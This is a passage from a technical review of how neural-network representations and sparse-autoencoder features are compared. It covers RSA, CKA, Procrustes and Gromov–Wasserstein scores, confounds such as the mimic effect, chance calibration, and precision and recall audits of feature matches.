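Comparing the order of the distances instead of their sizes largely solves the problem. One input out of 10,000 is involved in only 0.02 per cent of the distances, so however far it moves, it can greatly change only a small share of the ranks. For rank-based scores, *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) gives bounds that depend only on the proportion of outliers.

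Another option is a version of CKA that counts only close neighbours. In an artificial test, Davari and colleagues moved half of the points as a group. The score from a narrow version did not change, while ordinary CKA fell below 0.2. But they also found the narrow version less informative about real networks. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) finds that it depends more than linear CKA on which images are sampled. It still varied slightly more with 30,000 images than linear CKA did with 10,000.

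Having too few inputs causes the opposite error. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) explain in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that CKA approaches 1 when there are many more units than inputs, even if the two systems are unrelated. With that many dimensions, the responses to any two inputs are nearly at right angles, so both systems have almost the same table of dot products. For unrelated, normally distributed responses with equal variance, CKA is about p / (p + n), where p is the number of units in each system and n is the number of inputs. That gives 0.94 for 16,000 units and 1,000 inputs. A debiased version of CKA, which can range from −1 to 1, corrects for this.

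### Inputs that make unlike systems look alike

Two systems can respond to entirely different properties of their inputs and still get a high RSA score, if inputs that are alike in one property are also alike in the other. For example, one system might respond only to shininess and the other only to shape. If the test images are balloons, light bulbs and dogs, both systems will put the balloons near the light bulbs and far from the dogs.

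Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this the mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, and they produced it in trained networks. They trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs and a second on the same photographs with one pixel added to each, whose position indicated the class. The second network learned to use only the pixel, so its accuracy was nearly perfect with the pixel and close to chance without it, while the first network ignored the pixel.

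The RSA score between these networks depended on where the pixels were. When Dujmović and colleagues placed them so that classes the first network represented as similar had pixels close together, the score came close to that for two ordinarily trained networks. It was much lower when the positions were unrelated to those similarities, and it was low for every arrangement when the test images had no added pixel. They call this dependence on the test images the modulation effect.

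The same trick worked on brain recordings. A network that relied entirely on a small patch in each image matched recordings from a macaque's visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. In both experiments, however, the researchers used one system's distances to decide where to put the pixels or patches, and an accidental confound is unlikely to produce such a close match.

In their last experiment, which needed no such knowledge, they arranged the pixels by category, with animate things on one side of the image, inanimate things on the other, and faces separate from bodies within the animate group. This was enough to match human brain scans as well as a network trained on natural images did, while random positions scored significantly lower. Real categories often have this structure. Dogs are more like cats than like aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a system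 that uses any one of these could resemble a system that uses another.

This shows that a high score on natural images is weak evidence that two systems use the same properties. As Dujmović and colleagues point out, it does not show that confounds explain published similarities between networks and brains. Statistical corrections help only with confounds that the researcher has thought of. A later paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), encourages studies that manipulate the images to test a particular theory.

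Text has confounds of the same kind. Suppose one dictionary has features only for topics and another only for formatting. If a collection's contracts all have numbered clauses, its recipes bullet points and its news reports plain paragraphs, both dictionaries would group the documents the same way. If the contracts were reformatted as plain paragraphs, only the formatting dictionary would group them with the news reports.

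### What counts as a row

Before computing any of these scores, a researcher has to decide which inputs to include and whether to average them into groups. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how much these decisions matter. They used vowels because phoneticians can measure how vowels should be arranged without using a model. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract give each vowel a position on a plane, and the distances between vowels on that plane serve as a reference for RSA.

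Each row in their tables is the average of all recordings of one vowel category. Across 15 languages, the median RSA with the reference was 0.900 for pre-trained speech and audio models and 0.854 for simple spectral measurements with no learning. The question was how much the researcher's choices could change such a gap.

Khaous and Wisniewski compared one speech model with one spectral baseline on random sets of the 28 English vowel categories in their data, drawing 500 sets at each of several sizes. The speech model's average lead hardly depended on the size of the set, at 0.055 for five categories and 0.059 for all 28. But the gaps for two random sets of five differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the average lead. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the baseline would score higher on roughly a third of sets of five, but almost never on sets of 20.

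Merging the 28 categories into 12 also favoured the weaker representations, raising the scores of the six weakest by 0.12 on average and those of the six strongest by only 0.03. In Polish, the only language where the spectral baseline was ahead, raising the minimum recording length from 0 to 100 milliseconds shrank the baseline's lead from 0.047 to 0.002.

The choice of score affected the size of the gap less than the choice of categories did. Khaous and Wisniewski put each score on a scale from an untrained network to a perfect match. The gap between pre-trained models and spectral measurements covered 9.4 per cent of that scale with RSA, 8.7 per cent with CKA and 6.7 per cent with Procrustes. Across random sets of 14 categories, the 25th and 75th percentiles of the gap differed by 10.7 per cent of the RSA scale.

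The paper's title is too strong for rankings of models, however. These are the rank correlations for English among the 16 trained and spectral representations:

| What changes | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Which 20 categories | 0.92 |
| Which 14 categories | 0.84 |
| RSA or Procrustes | 0.64 |
| Which 5 categories | 0.31 |

With 14 or more categories, switching from RSA to Procrustes changed the ranking more than switching categories did. The choice of categories mattered more only for very small sets, but some languages do have few vowels, such as Spanish with about five. The random sets came only from English, so the figures may not apply to other languages. In any language, though, no choice of score can undo a decision the researcher made before computing it.

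### Equal scores with differently organised units

A rotation can change every unit while leaving RSA and CKA unchanged, but training might never produce such a rotation. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can produce a similar result. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST handwritten digits and compared the 800 units just before the output layer.

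Twenty baseline networks learned only to classify the digits. Another 20 had an extra training term that made two units respond more alike across images if the same digit activated both most strongly, and less alike if different digits did. This turned a continuous range of units into distinct groups, each specialized for one digit.

To measure the change, they treated each unit as a point, placed near other units with similar responses. They then compared the clouds of points using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which spreads the weight of each point in one cloud over the points in the other so that the distances within the two clouds agree as well as possible. They converted the result to a similarity score, where 1 means the clouds have the same shape. All four similarity scores below are relative to the baseline networks.

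| Measure | Baseline networks | Networks with grouped units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Mean accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

None of the differences in the first three rows is statistically significant. Bertram and colleagues also estimated each unit's contribution to a digit's score by multiplying its activation by the size of the corresponding gradient. The overlap between different digits' contribution patterns fell from 0.463 to 0.407, so the grouped networks used more specialised sets of units for each digit.

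This is good evidence that RSA, CKA and Procrustes can stay nearly constant while the organisation of the units changes a great deal. It is weaker evidence for the Gromov–Wasserstein score, because the extra training term was designed to group the units and the score measures the shape of the cloud they form, so a large fall was to be expected. Bertram and colleagues have not yet tested whether the score tracks known differences between circuits.

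When the extra term was five times as strong, the standard scores also fell, with RSA dropping to 0.897 and CKA to 0.936, while Gromov–Wasserstein similarity fell to 0.284.

The blur result is the least secure, because the difference is significant only when the three heaviest levels of blur are pooled. On clear digits, the grouped networks were slightly but significantly less accurate, at 98.3 per cent compared with 98.6 per cent. The extra term also sharpened the units' responses and changed their connections, so the experiment cannot show which of these changes, if any, made the networks less robust. It also tested only one shallow design on one easy task.

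In a second set of experiments, Bertram and colleagues used recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, as well as several larger networks. They picked about 100 units from each system, either spread across the population or concentrated in ten tight groups, and compared each sample with the full population. In the retina, RSA was 0.89 for the spread sample and 0.95 for the grouped one, while CKA was 0.97 and 0.98. Both samples scored as similar to the full population, although the grouped one left out large parts of it.

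This pattern was less consistent in the artificial networks than Bertram and colleagues suggest. The grouped sample scored lower in a model of mouse visual cortex (RSA of 0.75 compared with 0.88, and CKA of 0.85 compared with 0.94) but higher in a vision transformer. Still, a few per cent of the units often reproduced most of the population's score. A high score between two dictionaries could likewise come from a small fraction of their features.

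A Gromov–Wasserstein score uses only the distances among one dictionary's features and the distances among the other's. It is better suited to comparing the dictionaries' overall organisation, and would not reveal whether they contain the same features. Two dictionaries with the same pattern of clusters could score 1 even if their features fired on unrelated inputs.

### What activations alone cannot determine

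A score based only on activations cannot depend on what the network does with them. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves a version of this for the training of a network's output layer. Let a be the activation entering that layer and e the error in its output on one example. The gradient for the layer's weights is the product of the two vectors, so the dot product of the gradients for two examples is

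(a · a′) × (e · e′)

Suppose two tasks use the same activations but different labels, such as "yes" and "no" for one and "true" and "false" for the other. If the network assigns probability only to the current task's labels, the two tasks' errors involve different outputs, so e · e′ is always 0. Training on one task then changes weights that the other does not use. No score based on activations alone, including CKA and RSA, can distinguish these two tasks.

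Sweeney also tested this with language models. When every task used the same fixed prompt prefix, the activations were identical and only the label words differed. Activation-based scores then picked the best source of training data 20 per cent of the time, the same as chance, while a score that also used the errors picked it 66.7 per cent of the time. The theorem concerns updates to the output layer, not dictionaries, but similar reasoning applies to them. Shuffling a dictionary's decoder directions among its features would ruin the reconstruction but leave the table of firing strengths unchanged, so the CKA between the tables before and after the shuffle would still be 1.

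Scores based on activations are more informative about how well another system could read the same information. Kriegeskorte and Wei's argument for this assumes that noise is equal in every direction. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, researchers can meet this assumption by first transforming the responses. Bertram and colleagues agree that RSA and CKA are useful for judging how well another system could read the information, but they object to treating a high score as evidence of the same internal organisation.

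Almudévar and Ortega measured how often one network's activations could replace another's while keeping at least 95 per cent of its accuracy. As representational similarity approached 1, replacement became almost certain to succeed, but it also often succeeded when similarity was low. A high score is therefore good evidence that two systems can do the same task, while a low score is poor evidence that they cannot. Klabunde and colleagues describe a way to catch scores that miss real differences. If two networks give different outputs, and the difference does not come entirely from the final classification layer, their representations must differ somewhere, so a score that shows no difference at any layer is wrong.

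Choosing the right inputs or rows can also make an ordinary score more informative. RSA separated the pixel-based networks from normal ones once the test images had no added pixel. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reports that more accurate image classifiers are less like the brain, and RSA reproduces this result when each row is a category.

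### Scoring two dictionaries

A researcher who wants one score for two dictionaries has to choose which table to compare. Reconstructed activations are a poor choice when both dictionaries describe the same layer. Two dictionaries that both reconstruct the activations well must produce similar reconstructions, even if their features differ.

Firing strengths are more informative, but CKA can give them misleading scores. For example, suppose one dictionary has 100 uncorrelated features, one with a variance of 100 and the rest with a variance of 1. A second dictionary has the same strong feature but 99 unrelated weak ones. A third has all the features of the first, each split into four equal parts that never fire together. If the features fire rarely enough that subtracting their means makes little difference, the first dictionary's CKA scores with the other two are as follows.

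| Second dictionary | CKA | Procrustes score |
|---|---|---|
| One shared strong feature, 99 unrelated ones | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| The same features, each split into four | 0.50 | 0.50 |

CKA ranks the dictionary that shares almost nothing far above the one that contains all the same information, and Procrustes does not distinguish the two. The imbalance in this example is realistic, because a handful of features supplied half the total energy in the larger dictionaries that Suvorikova and colleagues studied. Giving every feature the same variance would reduce the influence of the strong ones, but it would also give rare features, whose strengths are the hardest to estimate, as much weight as common ones.

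RSA can also compare how decoder directions are arranged in two dictionaries. The researcher first matches features across the dictionaries, for example by when they fire, and then uses each matched pair as a row. RSA on these rows tests whether features that are close together in one dictionary have counterparts that are close together in the other. This works even when the two models have activations of different sizes. But the rows depend on the matching. If only 42 per cent of features have a match, as in Paulo and Belrose's comparison of two training runs, the score leaves out the other 58 per cent, which are the ones most likely to lower it. If several features share a counterpart, that counterpart's direction appears in several rows.

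In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) make the strongest claim for whole-dictionary comparisons. They trained TopK autoencoders on the outputs of many image and text models, then compared the models by the similarities each gave between inputs. The sparse features were typically more alike across models than the original dense activations, including between image and text models.

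Their explanation is that different models agree on which attributes an input has but represent those attributes with different directions and strengths. If the directions within each model are nearly perpendicular, the dot product between two inputs' activations is approximately

sum over shared attributes of (strength in input 1 × strength in input 2) + interference + noise

When the interference and the noise are small, two inputs are close neighbours mainly because they share many attributes. Bangachev and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, an input should have largely the same neighbours in different strong models, even if larger distances differ. This may be why earlier studies found that better models have more similar nearest neighbours but found only a very weak trend with CKA.

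The result supports the idea that models share attributes, but it does not show that their individual features match, which is a limit of any score based on similarities between inputs. Some of the improvement could also arise simply because an autoencoder's offset can absorb much of the average activation. Bangachev and colleagues found that subtracting this average and scaling every vector to length 1 consistently made models more alike, so the fairest comparison is with dense activations processed the same way.

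Two models could also look more or less alike depending only on which words a researcher tests. In tests on single English words, language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones. Bangachev and colleagues attribute this to noise that is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, because training data contains more examples of common words.

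## Choosing a measure for a given job and testing it

No measure suits every job, and each has a weakness that a second measure can expose. The table gives a starting point for each of the five main reasons people compare features.

| Job | Start with | What it can miss | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicates in one dictionary | Signed decoder cosine | Features with the same direction may fire in different contexts, so deleting one loses information | Jaccard and overlap, token by token |
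| Grouping features by topic | Phi over paragraphs | Two features may be associated only through a third, such as one for legal text | Partial correlation |
| Matching features across dictionaries for the same layer | Layer error, which combines direction, firing and strength | One feature's counterpart may be several features | Energy-weighted transport |
| Tracing features through layers | Decoder cosine between neighbouring residual-stream dictionaries | A feature may help produce another that writes a different direction | Virtual weights times firing strengths, then ablation |
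| Predicting the side effects of steering | Gradient estimates of the feature's effects | A large push may have effects that a small one does not | Real steering, at several strengths and in several kinds of text |

Zhang and Wang argue that decoder cosine is the right measure of redundancy. It works well for finding candidates, but their own features for "the" and "whose" show why co-activation must be checked afterward. For steering, it is not enough to know the text on which a feature fires. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) warns that a label based on the contexts where a feature fires most strongly may describe when the feature is active rather than what steering with it does.

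A threshold that works for one dictionary may not work for another, even on the same model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares features for words that start with "a" or with "a" and a particular second letter. The median decoder cosine between them was 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 features and 0.01 in one of 131,072.

The tests below go roughly from cheapest to most expensive, so a measure that fails an early one needn't go any further.

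### A realistic chance baseline

Simple formulas for chance similarity can be misleading. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calculates that two random choices of k features out of d have a Jaccard similarity of about k / (2d − k), which is 0.067 in its setting. The same formula applies to two features that each fire in k of d windows. But it assumes equal firing rates, and in the paper's ordinary TopK dictionary, most features were rarely used and a minority were heavily used. Two unrelated features that each fire in half of all windows have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 by chance, while for two rare features it is close to 0.

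*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how many features of a new kind of dictionary were novel, meaning that they overlapped little with any feature of an ordinary one. As a baseline that preserves firing rates, the researchers drew 20 random sets of inputs for each feature, each the same size as the set on which the feature fired. Many of these random sets also counted as novel, so part of the apparent novelty came from rarity alone. A second, equally useful baseline was the novelty score between two ordinary dictionaries that differed only in their random seed, which was already 0.68.

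A better baseline than random sets of inputs pairs one feature's activations on each document with the other feature's activations on a different document of similar length. This keeps each feature's firing rate, activation strengths and bursts, and removes only the link between the two features. Random sets of inputs don't reproduce the bursts. For decoder cosine, the artificial directions described earlier serve as the baseline.

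Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give a general recipe for correcting a score for chance. They shuffle the inputs of one system, recompute the score, and repeat this K times. With K = 200 and an error rate of 5 per cent, they sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one and take the 191st smallest as a threshold, τ. Then

calibrated score = max(0, (score − τ) / (highest possible score − τ))

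Calibration sets any score at or below the threshold τ to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. This can reverse a ranking. For example, a score of 0.6 with a τ of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a score of 0.5 with a τ of 0.2 becomes 0.375.

The shuffle test assumes that inputs would be interchangeable if the two systems were unrelated. Neighbouring tokens are not interchangeable, so researchers should shuffle whole documents. An error rate of 5 per cent is far too high for a large search, since about 5,000 of 100,000 unrelated pairs would exceed their thresholds. Researchers who report the best of many scores should compare it with the best score from each shuffle.

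### What calibration did to a well-known result

Gröger and colleagues used their recipe to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 images with accompanying text, and kept the highest score over all pairs of layers, as the original study had done. Raw scores are biased towards large models because wider layers have a higher CKA by chance and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the highest. The researchers therefore also took the maximum over all pairs of layers in every shuffle.

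| Score | Correlation with the language model's capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that models come to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between inputs, and call this the Aristotelian view. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that this contrast is hard to interpret because the neighbour scores and the global scores differ both in scale and in what they compare.

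Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, raise the stronger objection that the calibration itself may have removed the trend. CKA's chance level varies between layers, and they found that the threshold for a maximum over layers follows the pair with the highest chance level. In the LLaMA-1 models, calibrating the maximum changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, though there were only three sizes. When they fixed the layer in advance and kept the original study's preprocessing, the trend in CKA had the same sign before and after calibration in all four families of language models. So it is still open whether models also converge in their overall distances.

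Preprocessing mattered as much as calibration. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the trend in CKA after subtracting chance was 0.70 with the original preprocessing and −1.00 when the researchers only scaled each activation vector to length 1. Anyone who searches over layers or dictionaries for the best score should therefore also report the score for a layer or dictionary chosen in advance.

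### Planted duplicates and known non-matches

The next test uses pairs for which the researcher already knows the right answer. Li copied each dictionary, reordered the features and rescaled their directions, then made the opposite change to the encoders so that every contribution stayed the same. All 640 sampled pairs passed the ablation test, unlike the pairs in the copies with shuffled encoders.

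Li also trained dictionaries whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. None of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. This is a fairly easy control, because those dictionaries reconstructed the activations less well and had at least twice as many active features per token. None of Li's shuffled partners passed either. They are a fairer comparison, because shuffling changes only the matches.

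An exact copy is the easiest duplicate to find, so it's worth planting harder ones. A researcher can split a feature into two that share its direction and fire on alternate documents. The earlier formulas for an even split give the expected scores. Other copies can have a slightly different direction or miss some of the original's inputs. Some should fire rarely, since scores are least reliable for rare features. The non-matches should also be easy to mistake for duplicates, such as features that write the same direction on unrelated inputs, or that always fire together but write perpendicular directions. If a measure ranks many of these above the planted duplicates, no threshold will separate the two groups well.

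### Changes that should and should not move the score

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed judging a similarity measure like a medical test, by its sensitivity and specificity. The score should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and stay the same under changes that don't (specificity).

They first tried two simple tests on the language model BERT. To test specificity, they compared networks trained from different random seeds. A weighted version of CCA failed this test because it gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two such networks than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. To test sensitivity, they deleted directions from a layer's activations, starting with those along which the activations vary least. They recorded when each measure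 gave a larger difference from the original layer than it gave between two seeds, and how accurately a simple classifier could still judge a sentence's sentiment from the remaining directions. The classifier's accuracy was 80 per cent before any deletions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

| Measure | Share of directions deleted before the score registered it | Accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
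| Weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Their full procedure scores a measure by a correlation instead of pass or fail. They collect representations that differ in known ways and take the most accurate one as a reference. For each of the others, they use the measure to compute its distance from the reference and record the difference in accuracy. The score is the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences. On the deletion test, CKA scored 0.75, Procrustes 0.86 and weighted CCA 0.87. When the representations came from different layers and seeds, CKA did best on the same sentiment task, at 0.91, and weighted CCA worst, at 0.83. Procrustes was near the top on both. On the hardest tests, where the networks differed only in their seeds and the task was unlike the training data, no measure scored above 0.25.

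The correlation also corrects a mistake in the simple test, which treats every difference between seeds as noise. Ding and colleagues studied 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned with different seeds. The copies were about equally accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy on one harder test ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. All three measures partly tracked these differences, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.57. So a measure that responds to the seed may be detecting a real difference in how the networks behave. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, includes some tests based on networks' predictions and others based on differences that the researchers built into the networks.

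For features, the size of an ablation effect can replace accuracy. Reordering the dictionary should not change the score, and neither should rescaling a direction while inversely rescaling its strengths. Turning a feature's direction away from the original in small steps should change the score, and so should silencing the feature on a growing share of documents. Decoder cosine will not detect the silencing at all, and co-activation will not detect the change in direction, which is another reason to use them together.

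### A second corpus

A researcher should fix the similarity threshold on one corpus and apply it unchanged to another. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* gives the general rule that a test must not be run on the data used to choose it. Decoder cosine doesn't depend on the text, but whether a high cosine predicts similar effects may depend on it.

Li repeated the ablation test on 500 new images. The number of pairs that passed changed from 304 to 316 in one setting, from 1,057 to 1,045 in another and from 1,790 to 1,783 in the third. These small changes are good evidence that the result does not depend on the particular images used. But the new images came from the same collection as the old ones, so the test is not good evidence that the result would hold for other kinds of images, such as medical scans.

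Text on a different topic is a harder test. Suvorikova and colleagues found that five small dictionaries matched less well on stories about family than on stories about animals. Giving no weight to topic words such as "mom", which made up 3.4 per cent of positions, still left 78 per cent of the difference. A corpus can therefore affect how well dictionaries match through words that have no obvious connection with its topic.

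### A causal check on both sides of the threshold

The last test is to intervene on the model for a random sample of feature pairs, including pairs that the measure rejects. The researcher should first confirm that both features fire, since some near-perfect matches in Bal's toy model involved features that never did. Sampling saves time. At the speed of Li's output test in one setting, 1,200 pairs would take about 22 minutes and 100,000 would take 30 hours.

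In a hypothetical audit, a researcher wants to find features in one dictionary that have the same effect under steering, and lists 100,000 candidate pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.3. Of these, 3,000 exceed the chosen threshold of 0.7.

| | Pairs | Sampled | Passed | Estimated passes in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 3,000 | 200 | 140 | 2,100 |
| Below the threshold | 97,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,940 |

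Precision is 140/200, or 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 6 points. Recall, which also depends on the passing pairs below the threshold, is

2,100 / (2,100 + 1,940) = 52%

The group below the threshold is 32 times as large as the group above it, so it contains nearly as many passing pairs, even though only 2 per cent of its pairs pass, compared with 70 per cent of those above.

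Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, works out the uncertainty for the same problem in legal searches, where lawyers need to know how many relevant documents a search has missed. If R_1 and R_0 are the estimated passes above and below the threshold, then

variance of recall = (R_0² × variance of R_1 + R_1² × variance of R_0) / (R_1 + R_0)⁴

For each group, the variance of the estimated number of passes is N² × p(1 − p)/n × (1 − n/N), where N is the size of the group, n the number sampled and p the share that passed. The standard error is 94 pairs for the group above the threshold and 427 for the group below it. Estimated recall is 52 per cent, with a standard error of 0.056 and a 95 per cent interval of 41 to 63 per cent. The sample below the threshold accounts for 96 per cent of the variance of recall, so checking more pairs above it would hardly narrow the interval.

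Webber found that this normal approximation is unreliable when passes are very rare. He recommends simulating plausible numbers of passes for each group from a beta-binomial distribution and taking the middle 95 per cent of the resulting recalls. With 20 passes below the threshold, this method gives about the same interval, roughly 42 to 63 per cent.

If the researcher had sampled only above the threshold, the audit would have reported a precision of 70 per cent and found no missed pairs, because it looked for none. The same 140 passes out of 200 are compatible with almost any recall:

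| True pass rate below the threshold | Missed pairs | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2% | 194 | 92% |
| 2% | 1,940 | 52% |
| 10% | 9,700 | 18% |

Medical researchers call this verification bias. As *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains, doctors recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only when a blood test result exceeds some level, so little is known about cancers in men whose results are lower. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that checking only positive results makes a test look more sensitive than it is.

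A small sample below the threshold is not much better than none. With 100 pairs instead of 1,000, there would be a 13 per cent chance of finding no passes and so estimating recall at 100 per cent. In one of Webber's examples, with 100 documents sampled on each side, the true recall is 25 per cent but the estimates average 31 per cent.

Dividing the lower group makes better use of the same effort. Suppose 7,000 pairs lie just below the threshold and 20 per cent of them would pass, compared with 0.6 per cent of the other 90,000. Sampling 300 from the first group and 700 from the second would reduce the margin of error for recall from 11 points to 8. It would also show that lowering the threshold to include the 7,000 pairs would raise recall to 87 per cent but cut precision to 35 per cent. That would be acceptable for a shortlist but not for merging duplicates automatically. After choosing the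 new threshold, the researcher would need a fresh sample to confirm these figures.

The check also has to pass very few unrelated pairs. If it wrongly passed 1 per cent of them, about half of the 20 passes below the threshold would be errors and the true recall would be about 68 per cent. The shuffled pairs from the earlier test give an estimate of this error rate.

Li's results include a real version of this audit. In the three settings, 59, 79 and 89 per cent of the matched pairs with decoder and encoder cosines both above 0.7 passed. None of the other 3,814 matched pairs did. Recall was therefore perfect, but only among pairs that one-to-one matching had already selected. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* found that the same decoder threshold had 70 per cent precision across layers but missed most of the strong effects. A threshold that works for matching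 dictionaries may therefore not work for tracing features.

### What a published claim should state

A claim that two features are similar, or that some share of features recurs, should give enough detail for someone else to compute the same number:

- the job, and what would count as a match for it
- the model, layer, type and width of dictionary, and number of training runs
- the formula, including the preprocessing, the window length and whether a cosine keeps its sign
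- the corpus, and how many documents came from it
- how the researcher chose the candidate pairs, and which features were left out
- the matching rule and threshold, and whether they were fixed in advance
- the chance baseline, and what it keeps realistic
- the intervention, its strength, the output recorded and the standard for passing
- precision and recall, with intervals

In a BatchTopK dictionary, whether a feature fires on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch, so the same text can give different co-activation scores. *MetaSAEs* (2026) solves this by giving each feature a fixed threshold, set on 5 million tokens to keep its firing rate about the same.

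A study should also report results for stricter and looser passing thresholds. In Li's hardest setting, 12 per cent of pairs passed when the limit on output error was 0.25. The share would have been 7.5 per cent at a limit of 0.1 and 16.3 per cent at 0.5.

Anyone reporting an interval should state which sources of variation it covers. Pairs that share a feature are not independent, so Li resampled features and kept all of a feature's pairs together. Suvorikova and colleagues resampled whole documents. With five training runs, however, they found that the standard error from the choice of seed was 0.0038, about twice the 0.0018 from the choice of documents. An interval based only on documents would therefore be too narrow for a claim about dictionaries from future training runs.

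A fair summary of the invented audit would be that an estimated 70 per cent (64 to 76) of pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.7 have the same steering effect. Among all pairs with a cosine above 0.3 that have the same steering effect, an estimated 52 per cent (41 to 63) have a cosine above 0.7. The summary should also mention that nobody checked pairs with a cosine below 0.3.
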